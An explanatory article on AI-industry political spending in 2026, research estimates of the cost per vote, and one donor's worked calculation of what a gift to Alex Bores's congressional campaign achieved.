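Complaints under that ban usually concern companies with no real business. For example, Campaign Legal Center alleged that someone had used Ardleigh Impact Corporation, registered in Delaware in 2023, to hide the source of more than $2.5 million in gifts to six committees. Public First Action is harder to describe as a front because it lobbies and runs public education campaigns. Its transfers to super PACs are legal if its leaders decided on them without instructions from donors.

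### The dispute over Public First Action

In spring 2026, Transformer argued that Public First Action was doing what it criticised AI companies for. The group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue, but it had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors who provided the money. None of that money could have come from Anthropic's restricted gift. The transfers later grew to at least $21 million.

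Transformer contrasted this with Leading the Future, whose super PACs got nearly all their money from donors named in their filings. It also noted that many of Public First's named donors come from communities that value openness. The criticism carries some weight because Transformer's main funder also pays for much of the work on AI safety.

Public First Action declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, who gave to the Public First super PAC under his own name, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, as Transformer acknowledged, but his answer doesn't address whether a group that campaigns for transparency should follow it.

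Two Supreme Court rulings support donor privacy better than Cohen's argument does. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, because members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In 2021 it struck down California's demand that charities give state officials the names of their largest donors.

Some supporters of AI regulation have particular reasons to worry about being named as donors. An OpenAI employee may not want to be seen funding opponents of a super PAC that the company's president helped to finance. Others may fear the government. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), it briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, and its military labelled the company a security risk.

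The Supreme Court has treated election spending differently. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules for election advertising, because voters can judge a message better if they know who paid for it. This is the main weakness in the privacy argument, which fits gifts for lobbying and public education better than the super PAC money Transformer complained about. Amodei and his colleagues gave similar sums openly, but the donors who chose the 501(c)(4) may have had more to fear.

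The secrecy also leaves an important criticism of the network unanswered. Some critics contend that Anthropic wants regulation to hold back its competitors, and most of the largest named donors to Public First work there. The criticism would be stronger if the unnamed donors work there too, and weaker if they are philanthropists with no stake in any AI company. Only the group can settle the question, and it could do so without naming anyone, for example by publishing how much of its money came from people who work for AI companies or invest in them.

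The charge that Public First Action is inconsistent about transparency is fair, because the demands for reports on frontier models and for campaign finance reports both rest on the argument that outsiders cannot judge what an organisation is doing if it alone holds the facts. Its defenders can reply that the first kind of report is meant to reveal dangers to the public, while the second is meant to prevent corruption and inform voters. Transformer accepted this distinction. The inconsistency doesn't weaken the case for regulating AI.

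### The complaints against Leading the Future

Campaign Legal Center's complaint of 5 May 2026 about the Leading the Future network is about the companies that the network's super PACs pay, not the super PACs' donors. Think Big had made 96.8% of its payments to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had made 94.4% of its payments to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025, use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and have no website. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees.

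Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge only pass the money on, and that the law therefore requires the super PACs to name the firms that do the work. The payments totaled about $10.5 million when it complained. By late October, Think Big had paid Lantern $21.3 million and American Mission had paid Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny. The network says its methods are legal.

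The firms may want to avoid publicity. Campaign Legal Center suggests some don't want their names linked to opposition to AI regulation, or to a network that works with both parties. But the secrecy also makes coordination harder to detect, because outsiders can't check whether a consultant has recently worked for the candidate.

Two of the network's smaller gifts came through companies. Campaign Legal Center had to use an old news report to connect Lonsdale Enterprises to Joe Lonsdale. Its complaint attributes the other gift, from Perplex AI, to Perplexity, a government contractor that may not give to super PACs, so even a watchdog that studied the filings did not distinguish the two companies.

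Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), doesn't name its donors either. Transformer considers this less serious than Public First Action's secrecy, because Build American AI isn't the network's main tool for influencing elections and isn't known to have funded its super PACs. The group still tries to shape opinion during election years. Campaign Legal Center cites a Wired report that Build American AI paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, and their followers have no way to find out who provided the money.

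For a voter, Public First Action's secrecy about its donors probably matters more than Leading the Future's secrecy about who made its advertisements, because a group's funding reveals more about its interests. Leading the Future's secrecy is more likely to break the law, because committees must report whom they pay, while a 501(c)(4) may keep most donors' names private. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) criticises both sides. It includes Anthropic and OpenAI among donors that have given over $180 million to super PACs and 501(c)(4)s, and calls for stronger disclosure rules for all of them.

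## What research says about buying votes with campaign money

Campaign finance reports show what each side spent, but not how many votes the spending changed. Political scientists have tried to measure that since the 1970s, mostly in general elections. In the most thorough recent study of television advertising, one extra vote cost an estimated $125 to $365, depending on the office. The evidence is much thinner for primaries, where both AI networks did most of their spending in 2026.

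### Why winners usually spend more

In 2020 the average House incumbent raised over $2.7 million, the average challenger raised a little over $400,000, and incumbents won 96% of their races. The incumbents' fundraising advantage need not be why they won. The Institute for Free Speech's *Money's Not Enough* (2022) argues that incumbents both raise more and win more because voters know their names and they already have a network of supporters. The institute opposes limits on political giving, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the logic is sound. Many donors want to be on good terms with the eventual winner, so a popular candidate would attract more money than a rival even if campaign spending had no effect on the result.

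Incumbents also distort the figures in the opposite direction, because they spend most when they are in trouble. The candidates in a safe House seat spend about $500,000 combined on average, compared with over $2.5 million in the closest races, according to LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*. Someone who compared only incumbents might find that the heaviest spenders did worst and conclude that spending loses votes.

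Early studies found that campaign spending won many votes for challengers but few for incumbents. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno replied that incumbents' spending seemed ineffective only because the most endangered incumbents spent the most. To correct for this, they estimated each incumbent's spending from their spending in the previous election. Gary Jacobson (1990) rejected their model and defended the older finding. Erikson and Palfrey (1998), in *Campaign Spending and Incumbency*, reexamined House races from the 1970s and 1980s and agreed with Green and Krasno that incumbents' spending matters, though new spending seems to do less for those who have served longer.

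Some researchers still think the plain correlation between money and votes is close to money's actual effect. *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2016) found that votes rose with money in almost a straight line in House and Senate elections from 1980 to 2014. The same line would appear if popular candidates attracted more money, so the paper's case depends on the statistical model it used to separate the two effects.

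### Studies that separate money from popularity

*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes* (Levitt, 1994) compares House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Suppose a challenger spends $300,000 and wins 40% of the vote, then spends $800,000 against the same incumbent and wins 41%. The candidates and the district haven't changed, so the extra $500,000 can explain at most a small gain. Levitt found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect that earlier studies had reported, and concluded that spending made very little difference for challengers or incumbents.

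Rematches are unusual, however. Voters have already heard of both candidates by the second race, so the method may understate the effect of money for a little-known candidate, such as a state legislator running for Congress for the first time.

In *Estimating the Effect of Campaign Spending on Senate Election Outcomes Using Instrumental Variables* (1998), the Yale political scientist Alan Gerber looked for factors that change how much a candidate can spend without changing how much voters like them. Economists call these instrumental variables. One he used was personal wealth, since a rich candidate can write a large cheque even when the campaign is going badly. He found that a dollar won roughly as many votes for an incumbent as for a challenger. He also estimated that the incumbent's usual spending advantage raised the incumbent's vote share by 6%, enough to decide many races. The method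 would mislead if wealth won votes in some other way, for example because a rich candidate was already famous as a local employer.

Levitt and Gerber agree that campaign spending has about the same effect whichever candidate spends the money, but they disagree about how large that effect is. This may be partly because Levitt studied House rematches and Gerber studied Senate races.

### Television advertising

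*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) is the broadest study of television advertising, covering more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. Stations broadcast to fixed groups of counties, known as media markets, so similar counties next to each other can see different amounts of advertising. Indiana County and Cambria County in Pennsylvania, for example, are neighbours, both largely rural, and each gave Mitt Romney about 58% of its vote in 2012. One is in the Pittsburgh market and the other in Johnstown–Altoona, so a campaign that buys more time in Pittsburgh reaches only one of them. The researchers compared many such pairs and, separately, all the counties for which they had data. They also tested whether future advertising seemed to affect past results, which would have meant that campaigns were advertising where they were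 already gaining, and found that it didn't.

The table shows how much a candidate gained by airing 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months. The last column shows the effect of moving from an extreme advertising disadvantage to an extreme advantage, which is close to the largest effect television ads could have.

| Contest | Gain from a lead of 100 ads (percentage points) | Gain from an extreme change in advertising (percentage points) |
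|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

Ads have more effect in lesser-known races because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 47% of people could not say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, compared with 15% for presidential candidates. Advertising reduced this lack of knowledge most in House races. Ads did little to change which party's supporters turned out, so they seem to work by persuading voters.

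Sides and colleagues estimated that, at 2016 advertising prices, a vote cost about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a governor's race. At that rate, a $2 million advertising advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes. Today's cost is probably higher, because consumer prices have risen by more than a third since 2016. The study directly compares the votes gained with past winning margins, but a voter who switches sides narrows the margin by two votes. If the estimates count each switch only once, narrowing the margin by one vote would cost half as much.

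The study gives no cost per vote for House races, where the cost depends heavily on geography. A New York City station broadcasts to around 20 million people, of whom fewer than 800,000 live in the 12th district, so a candidate there who buys broadcast television pays mostly to reach people who cannot vote in the race.

Ads aired in the summer had no effect on November's results, while those aired in September and October worked about equally well. Lynn Vavreck, one of the researchers, told The New Republic (*Do Political Ads Even Work?*) that the effects are small and fade quickly, but that "small does not mean inconsequential" in a close race.

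### Mail, phone calls and canvassing in general elections

Campaigns can test mail and doorstep visits more directly, by choosing at random which voters to contact. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such studies with nine new ones that they ran with Working America, a canvassing group. Their best estimate is that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence. At $1 per contact, persuading one voter would cost $800, or $175 at best, and canvassing costs far more than $1 per conversation.

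In the new experiments, Working America first recruited voters to an online survey that did not reveal its purpose. Canvassers then gave some of them a message about the candidates and others an unrelated message, and everyone who had answered the door received a second survey. People who open the door to a canvasser differ from those who don't, so the comparison included only people who had answered.

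Contact earlier in a campaign often seemed to work, but the effect faded. A television campaign for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, raised his support by about five points, but the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late summer raised support for the Democrat by about six points, but none of that gain remained near election day. The same canvassing in the final weeks had no measurable effect.

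The exceptions required unusual candidates and extensive research. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its view, then wrote to them about the Republican senator's record, which many had misunderstood. Support for his opponent rose by about four points among those who got the letter. Working America also used early experiments to find which voters responded to its message. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, and the evidence for these gains is weaker than a randomised trial would provide.

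These results conflict with the television study less than they seem to. A Senate candidate who airs 1,000 more ads than the opponent gains about half a point, an effect too small for most field experiments to detect. Kalla and Broockman had little evidence on television, and most of their studies measured the effect of one extra contact rather than a whole campaign. A television ad can be worth buying even if it persuades almost none of the people who see it, because it reaches so many.

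### Turnout

A campaign can also gain votes by getting existing supporters to the polls. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's canvassers raised turnout by nearly two percentage points among the people they reached. Kalla and Broockman think the same canvassers would have gained fewer net votes by trying to change minds, and suggest that campaigns may spend too little on turnout.

At two extra voters per 100 conversations, a campaign needs 50 conversations for each extra voter. If we assume, for illustration, that a canvasser earns $30 an hour and has six conversations in that time, each conversation costs $5 and each extra voter costs $250. Some of the extra voters will choose the opponent, which raises the cost per net vote. Sides and colleagues compared their television figures with the costs in Green and Gerber's 2019 book on voter turnout and found them comparable, especially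 for races below the presidency.

More of a candidate's supporters would stay home from a primary without a reminder, so a campaign has more people to mobilise. The experiments also found smaller effects in competitive general elections, where many voters hear from several campaigns.

### Primaries

Because the candidates in a primary share a party label, Kalla and Broockman expected campaigning to work better there than in general elections, and it did. An experiment during North Carolina's 2016 general election supports their explanation. Canvassers left leaflets about the race for governor and about a race for the state Supreme Court, where the ballot did not show candidates' parties. The leaflets gained about nine points in the court race and about four in the governor's race, and only the court result was statistically significant. (Some people may have had the leaflet in front of them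 when they answered the survey.)

The strongest result from a primary comes from Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic race for mayor, which had no incumbent. Canvassers spoke to voters six weeks before the vote, and a week later support for their candidate was about 11 points higher. The gain was still about nine points in the last week, but by then the survey was too small to rule out chance.

The other evidence from primary elections is thin. Kalla and Broockman found only seven estimates, from five studies, with an average gain of about 4.5 points and a margin of error wide enough to include zero. Three of the seven came from one 2007 study and showed gains of 18 points or more, each with a margin of error of at least 15 points. The two most precise estimates were 1.4 points for mail and 0.4 for recorded phone calls.

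The mail result appears to come from an experiment by Gerber. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports in its summary *Does Campaign Spending Work in the United States?* that mail widened an incumbent's margin in a congressional primary by 2.7%, equivalent to about 1.4 points of vote share. Similar mail had no effect for incumbents in three general elections. The comparison supports the idea that primaries are easier to influence, but voters in the primary probably already knew the incumbent.

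None of these experiments tested television advertising in a primary for an open House seat, the kind of race AI donors cared about most in 2026. Attack advertising, which made up much of Leading the Future's effort against Alex Bores, is another gap in the evidence. A 2007 review of research on negative campaigning found no good evidence that attacks win votes for the candidate who makes them, but it relied mainly on laboratory and observational studies. In a primary with several candidates, an attack can also send voters to someone other than the attacker's preferred candidate.

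### Early money

In 2017, Adam Bonica, a political scientist at Stanford, published the best-known study of early fundraising. He found that candidates who raised less than their rivals at the start were more likely to drop out within the first 90 days, and that in contested primaries the candidate who raised the most usually won. Early money also helps candidates win support from professional political organisations, including their party's House campaign committee.

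Bonica acknowledged that cause and effect could run the other way, because donors may give early to the candidates most likely to win. His results therefore have the same weakness as the raw comparison of spending and winning. They also give little reason to expect that a very large sum can make a weak candidate win. Carrick Flynn lost a 2022 House primary in Oregon by about two to one despite having seven times as much outside money as the winner.

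An early gift helps a campaign mainly by paying for staff and by contributing to a strong first quarter, which can bring endorsements and further gifts. It is therefore more useful if the campaign publicises its total. Spending the money on advertising at once is less useful, because the persuasive effects of advertisements and visits months before a vote fade, at least in general elections.

Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores's campaign, estimated in a post shortly before the June primary that a $3,500 gift gained about 25 votes on the day the campaign started (about $140 per vote) but only about four near the end (about $875 per vote). He based both estimates on his own judgement, and no experiment has tested the difference.

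### Why the first million matters more than the tenth

A candidate nobody knows can't win, so a campaign's first money helps the most. More than 5,000 challengers ran in House general elections between 1972 and 2006, and about half spent less than $100,000. Only one of those won, in 1974, according to the Institute for Free Speech (2009). This doesn't prove that $100,000 is a threshold, because hopeless candidates raise little and many of these challengers would have lost anyway, but it suggests that very few people win without spending some minimum amount.

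The number of votes gained per dollar must shrink eventually. About 90,000 people voted in each of the recent Democratic primaries in New York's 12th district. At a constant $200 per vote, $10 million would buy 50,000 votes, more than half of all those cast. The first $1 million is about $11 per voter, enough to introduce the candidate to most of them by mail and online. Before the tenth million, the campaign and its allies have already spent $100 per voter, and the next advertisement mostly reaches people who have seen the others or made up their minds.

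Researchers disagree about how soon returns fall. Sides and colleagues found that votes rose almost in proportion to a candidate's lead in advertising, and that returns fell only at very high levels. Leads of the size they observed moved the vote by about a point. But their result covers general elections in which both sides usually advertise, so it can't show what happens when one group spends millions in a small primary.

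Smith thinks returns on spending hardly diminish for a campaign like Bores's. He reports that canvassers at less promising street corners gained almost as many votes per hour as those at better ones, except the very best. He says the cap on donations keeps campaigns from raising enough to use up their good ways to spend money, and he describes Bores's staff as unwilling to pay for a graphic designer. This argument is much stronger for campaigns than for super PACs, which can keep spending long after the cheapest votes are gone.

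### What a vote costs

The experiments described here end in 2016 and the television data in 2018. Newer evidence, from the 2026 primaries, comes from people who worked on campaigns. In Iowa's Democratic Senate primary, Josh Turek trailed Zach Wahls by about 15 points before a super PAC spent about $10 million to support him, and he won by about 25, a swing of about 40 points. Smith attributes about 75,000 votes of that swing to the spending, or roughly $130 for each vote of margin, but prefers an estimate of $200 to allow for other causes. The swing is far larger than any effect in the television study. The race had no control group, so a strong debate or a damaging story about Wahls could also have contributed. The result is consistent with advertising working better in primaries, but it isn't strong enough evidence to establish the cost per vote.

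Smith also estimates that a good canvasser in Manhattan gains about a third of a vote per hour and a weaker one about a tenth. He arrived at these figures by lowering volunteers' own guesses, which were closer to one vote an hour. His estimates are plausible, since three conversations would gain a third of a vote at Philadelphia's rate of 11 votes per 100 conversations. However, some of the people persuaded would not go on to vote.

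The table collects the figures. "Natural experiment" means researchers compared similar places that happened to get different amounts of advertising. The figures marked as rules of thumb come from one campaign volunteer.

| Contest and method | Cost per extra vote | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| President, general election: television | $365 | Natural experiment, 2016 prices |
| President, general election: television | $170 | Separate natural experiment by Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2008 prices |
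| Senate, general election: television | $200 | Natural experiment, 2016 prices |
| Governor, general election: television | $125 | Natural experiment, 2016 prices |
| General election: mail or calls to persuade voters in the last two months | $800, or $175 at best | Randomised experiments, with an assumed $1 per contact |
| General election: canvassing to raise turnout | About $250 | Randomised experiment, with an assumed $5 per conversation |
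| House primary: mail | Not known | One randomised experiment found a gain, but its cost per vote is not available |
| Iowa Senate primary, 2026: super PAC advertising | $130–$200 | Rule of thumb |
| Manhattan House primary, 2026: $3,500 gift on the first day | $140 | Rule of thumb |
| Manhattan House primary, 2026: $3,500 gift near the end | $875 | Rule of thumb |
| Manhattan House primary, 2026: canvassing | $90–$300 | Rule of thumb for votes per hour, with an assumed wage of $30 an hour |

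Experimental estimates of the cost per vote come almost entirely from general elections, and the only figures for primaries are rules of thumb. Anyone estimating the value of a donation to a candidate like Bores therefore has to guess the cost per vote, the most important number in the calculation. Eric Neyman, who urged readers to donate to Bores in October 2025, assumed $300 per vote, three times his figure for a typical race, because campaigning costs more in New York.

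## A worked estimate of what one donation does

On 20 October 2025, the day Alex Bores announced his campaign for Congress, Eric Neyman published an estimate of what donating to the campaign would achieve. He calculated that $85,000 given that day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He also estimated that electing Bores would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by about 1 in 5,000. Neyman wanted Bores to win and planned to give him $7,000, but he showed his calculations, so readers can check them.

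### From dollars to winning chance

A gift changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have narrowly lost, so Neyman needed to know how likely a narrow loss was and how many votes each dollar adds.

He expected about 90,000 votes, as in the district's recent Democratic primaries. His best guess was 35% for Micah Lasher, 25% for Bores, 15% for Erik Bottcher (a city council member) and 25% for everyone else, but he thought the result could be very different. In a simple version of his calculation, the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, so the chance of a margin under one point is 1 in 30. If Bores has a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two, and an even chance of being second if he does, his chance of losing by less than a point is 1 in 90, or 1.1%.

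Neyman preferred a model that drew the candidates' vote shares at random around his guesses, which gave a 1.45% chance of losing by less than 1% of the vote. Because 1,000 votes is slightly more than 1% of 90,000, he put the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.

He had no good source for his estimate of $300 per extra vote. He estimated $100 for an ordinary primary from experts' casual remarks and his own sense of campaign budgets, then tripled it for Manhattan, partly because the district's wealthy residents would fund the race well. The $300 is the cost per net vote, so a voter who switches from the main rival counts as two votes.

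At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000. Those votes would turn any loss by fewer than 1,000 votes into a win, which raises the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points. Each percentage point therefore costs $187,500, which Neyman rounded to $190,000.

Smith, the campaign volunteer, says that about 2% of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer. The simple version of Neyman's model gives about 0.4% for this race. A lower figure is reasonable here, because 100 votes is a small share of 90,000 and many primaries draw far fewer voters. This rough check suggests that Neyman did not exaggerate the chance of a close finish.

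### Early money and the opposing super PAC

Neyman then adjusted the $190,000 for the timing of the gift. Political operatives had told him that early gifts are worth two to four times as much as late ones, partly because a strong first total may keep rivals out of the race. He used the low end of their range, since operatives have a reason to make giving sound urgent. He multiplied the value of gifts in 2025 by 2, and of gifts on launch day by 2.5, because campaigns announce their first-day totals. This cut the cost per point to about $95,000 for 2025 gifts and $75,000 for launch-day gifts.

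The other adjustment was for the risk that a well-funded Bores would provoke Leading the Future. Neyman thought the super PAC was 80% likely to enter the race anyway, and that it would then spend about $300,000 more if Bores raised an extra $1 million. He saw a further 5% chance that the extra money would draw it into the race, where it would spend about $2 million. He counted a super PAC dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donated dollar, so the expected extra spending cancels about 8.5% of the gift's value. He rounded this up to 10%, which gives his final figures of $105,000 per point for most of 2025 and $85,000 on launch day.

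In symbols, the whole calculation is:

**Increase in winning chance = (D ÷ c) × (q ÷ N) × m × (1 − d)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Neyman's value |
|---|---|---|
| D | Size of the gift | Any |
| c | Cost of one net vote | $300 |
| N | Largest loss that counts as narrow | 1,000 votes |
| q | Chance of losing by fewer than N votes | 1.6% |
| m | Multiplier for early money | 2.5 on launch day, 2 for the rest of 2025, 1 in 2026 |
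| d | Discount for provoking the super PAC | 10% |

A launch-day gift of $85,000 wins the candidate 283 votes. Each vote raises the chance of winning by 0.0016 percentage points, or 0.0036 after the multiplier and the discount, so together they add about one point. A $3,500 gift wins about 12 votes and adds about 0.04 points, or a 1 in 2,400 chance of changing the result.

The multiplier for early money is hard to defend for large sums. Bores raised about $1.2 million at his launch. At $85,000 per point, that would have added 14 percentage points to his chance of winning, yet a month later prices on the prediction market Kalshi implied a total chance of only 10.5%. The market was thin, with about $48,000 traded, and Neyman claimed his figure only for an additional gift. Still, either the market price was far too low or the first million dollars raised Bores's chance by much less than $85,000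 per point implies.

Neyman also argued for giving $7,000 rather than $3,500. The second $3,500, for the general election, would still count towards the campaign's early fundraising totals, and he thought raising those totals made up 50–60% of an early gift's value. With an 80% chance of a refund, the second $3,500 would cost the donor only $700 on average, so he rated it more than twice as valuable per dollar as the first. This assumes that people who judge a campaign by its totals don't subtract the money it can't use.

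### How far the answer could move

Another forum user rebuilt the calculation in Squiggle, a programming language that works with ranges instead of single numbers. The user accepted Neyman's structure and most of his inputs, and judged $300 per vote about right after a 15-minute search of the research. The agreement is weak evidence because the two versions share most of their assumptions.

The ranges were more informative. In the rebuilt model, a percentage point cost between $36,000 and $380,000, with 50% confidence, for gifts made in 2025 after launch day. The equivalent range from Neyman's margin of error was about $49,000 to $210,000. The rebuilt model's range was wider mostly because the user's high estimate of the cost per vote was ten times the low one. The user also suspected that 10% was too small a discount for provoking the super PAC, but had no evidence for a better number.

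The table starts from Neyman's figure of $105,000 per point for a gift in late 2025. It shows how that cost changes when one input changes and the others stay at his values. The alternative values are illustrative.

| Input | Neyman's value | Less favourable | Cost per point | More favourable | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per net vote | $300 | $1,000 | $347,000 | $100 | $35,000 |
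| Chance of a narrow loss | 1.6% | 0.8% | $208,000 | 3.2% | $52,000 |
| Multiplier for early money | 2 | 1 | $208,000 | 4 | $52,000 |
| Discount for the super PAC | 10% | 50% | $188,000 | 0% | $94,000 |

If all four inputs are unfavourable at once, a point costs $2.5 million. If all four are favourable, it costs about $8,000.

### The April revision

Two months before the primary, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes, down from his earlier estimate of 12, and raise his chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

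The value of a gift fell partly because the last fundraising report that could influence endorsements had passed, so gifts no longer had early-money value. The race had also attracted far more money than Neyman expected, and he had become slightly more sceptical about campaign spending in general, so he divided the value of a gift by about 2.5, which implies a cost of around $700 per vote. The race had stayed close, however, so he raised the value of each vote by about half. Together these changes put the cost of a point at roughly $310,000, more than three and a half times his launch-day figure.

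Neyman's estimate of Bores's overall chances had meanwhile risen from 20% to 30%, in line with prediction markets. He believed that Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favourable national coverage. If so, the 10% discount should have been an increase, because a gift that provoked more attacks would have done extra good. But Smith spoke to some voters on the street whom the advertisements had turned against Bores.

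Neyman's estimate of five votes is close to the four that Smith expected from a late gift of $3,500. Smith also thought that 250 votes would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point, which makes a point cost about $220,000. They moved in the same circles and reasoned in the same way, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In December 2025 Neyman rated gifts to Bores about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety charities such as the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to researchers. For donors who care only about preventing a takeover by AI systems, he put the ratio at about 10. The cost of a point tripled between December and April, which cuts those ratios to about 8 and 3. A donor with shares that have risen greatly in value can give a charity $2.33 for what it costs to give a campaign $1, so a ratio of 3 leaves the campaign little advantage. Neyman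 still preferred Bores in April, partly because he had come to think that a win would be worth more.

### What a seat in Congress is worth

The second half of the estimate turns a seat into lower risk by multiplying four numbers:

- **5%:** how much higher Neyman thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe is if the US government generally makes unwise decisions about AI than if it makes wise ones.
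- **10%:** Congress's share of the government's influence on the outcome.
- **2%:** how much better Congress would handle AI with Bores in it.
- **2:** a doubling, because about half of Bores's influence might come from outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

The product is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Since each point costs $85,000, that amount lowers the risk by 1 in 500,000. Taken literally, with 8 billion people alive, that saves about 16,000 lives on average, at roughly $5 each.

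A price this low should make a reader suspicious of the inputs. The 5% is a personal judgement that no data can check. Neyman puts the chance of an AI takeover at 25%, and someone who puts it at 1% could not believe that better government decisions would cut that risk by five percentage points. The 10% is easier to defend, since the president and the states have made most decisions on AI so far.

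The 2% depends on who would otherwise hold the seat. The alternative turned out to be Lasher, who had also sponsored the RAISE Act and would probably vote for most of the same AI laws. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). The two men would therefore differ mostly in what Bores did beyond voting. Bores has a master's degree in computer science, and Neyman thought he might be the only member of Congress to make AI safety his priority.

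Neyman thought Bores might get a $1 billion line for AI safety into a budget of about $7 trillion, improve the details of other members' AI bills, or sponsor a major safety law if the politics changed. He expected Bores to add about $50 million a year, on average, to government funding for safety research. The Democrats' majority in the new House would have helped Bores as a Democratic newcomer, and the negotiations over the FRONTIER Act would have given him an obvious opening. Still, one member is about 0.2% of Congress, so the 2% estimate assumes that Bores would have had ten times the average member's influence on AI policy and that his replacement, Lasher, will have nothing comparable. If Lasher does half of what Bores would have done, the estimate falls to 1%.

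The doubling is also generous. Neyman gave Bores, if elected, a 4% chance of a cabinet-level post, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president. For those chances alone to be worth as much as the House seat, the higher offices would have to give him about 16 times as much influence as the seat. Other effects, such as the effect on other politicians, could make up part of the difference. In April, Neyman reported hearing from people in Washington that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid safety positions for fear of Leading the Future, and he thought a Bores victory would have weakened that fear.

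If the 5%, the 10% and the 2% are each ten times too high and the doubling is wrong, the cost rises 2,000-fold, to more than $10,000 per life, and the gift is no longer an obvious bargain. A reader would have to be much more sceptical than Neyman on several points at once to reach that figure, but such scepticism is reasonable when every input is a guess.

Readers who reject the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe on this scale will find almost no value in the second half of the calculation, but they can still use the first. At $85,000 per point, the full seat has a notional price of $8.5 million. They can ask whether having Bores instead of Lasher is worth that much for ordinary reasons, such as better consumer protection or technical knowledge in Congress. Most would probably say no, because the two men's positions are so similar. Someone who thinks AI regulation does more harm than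 good would consider a win for Bores harmful.

Even people who agree that AI is dangerous can be unsure whether a candidate would help. One reader of Neyman's post, who believed that governments should halt frontier AI development, worried that Bores's description of safety as "pro-innovation" meant he would oppose a halt more firmly than an average Democrat. The reader thought Bores might still be better overall but was not sure.

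Neyman also guessed that the same $8.5 million could instead create about ten extra careers in AI policy. He judged that those ten careers would do less good than having Bores in Congress, perhaps by a factor of less than ten.

### The model and the result

The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that Lasher led Bores 39% to 35% in the Associated Press count, with 85% of the votes in. At Neyman's assumed turnout of 90,000, a four-point gap is 3,600 votes, more than three times his limit for a narrow loss. Each additional 10,000 voters would add 400 votes to the gap, and the final count may have changed the gap slightly.

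At $300 per vote, closing a gap of 3,600 votes would have cost about $1.1 million, or 309 more donors giving $3,500 each. At the April rate of $700 per vote, it would have cost $2.5 million, or 720 more donors.

Those sums look small beside what Bores's side had already spent. City & State (2026) cites a Politico tally of around $18 million in outside spending for him and roughly $8 million against him, while Fortune puts the spending for him at $19 million. The Candidate's *2026 NY-12 U.S. House Race* reports that his campaign had raised at least $2.9 million, compared with $2.1 million for Lasher's. Outside spending and campaign funds for Bores together came to about $21 million.

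That total gives a rough lower bound on the cost of a vote. If 90,000 people voted, Bores received about 31,500 votes, so his side spent about $670 for each of them. Many of those people would have voted for him anyway, which raises the cost of each vote the money won, but a vote taken from Lasher counts twice toward the margin. If the spending brought Bores half of his votes, and half of those came from Lasher, it cost about $890 per net vote, and closing the gap at that price would have taken another $3.2 million.

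The next vote probably cost more than the average one. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had recorded only $5.5 million in outside spending for Bores by early June, so around $13 million more seems to have arrived in the last three weeks, when many voters had already seen earlier advertisements. Neyman's estimate of $300 per vote cannot have held for the whole race, and his later estimate of $700 may also have been too low. The campaign itself could have spent less per vote, because most of the $21 million came from super PACs, which Neyman considered less efficient.

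Bores's loss is weak evidence about whether the estimate was good. Neyman gave Bores a 30% chance of winning, which made a loss 70% likely. If Bores's chance had been only 10%, a loss would have been slightly more likely, at 90%. The vote shares are better evidence. Neyman had guessed in October that Bores would finish ten points behind Lasher, and the gap was about four, so Neyman was right that the race could become close.

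But the margin doesn't show what closed the gap. Bores may have gained from the $18 million spent for him, from the coverage that Leading the Future's attacks brought, or from being a stronger candidate than Neyman assumed, and there was no similar race without the money for comparison. Axios made a related point about the other side's spending, warning that the result did not simply show that AI super PAC money worked.

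Before the vote, Smith predicted that people would judge the whole effort by whether Bores won. He pointed out that a gift changes nothing in a comfortable win or a comfortable loss. A $3,500 donation to Bores had a small chance of deciding the race, and the result does not change what that chance was worth when the donor gave.

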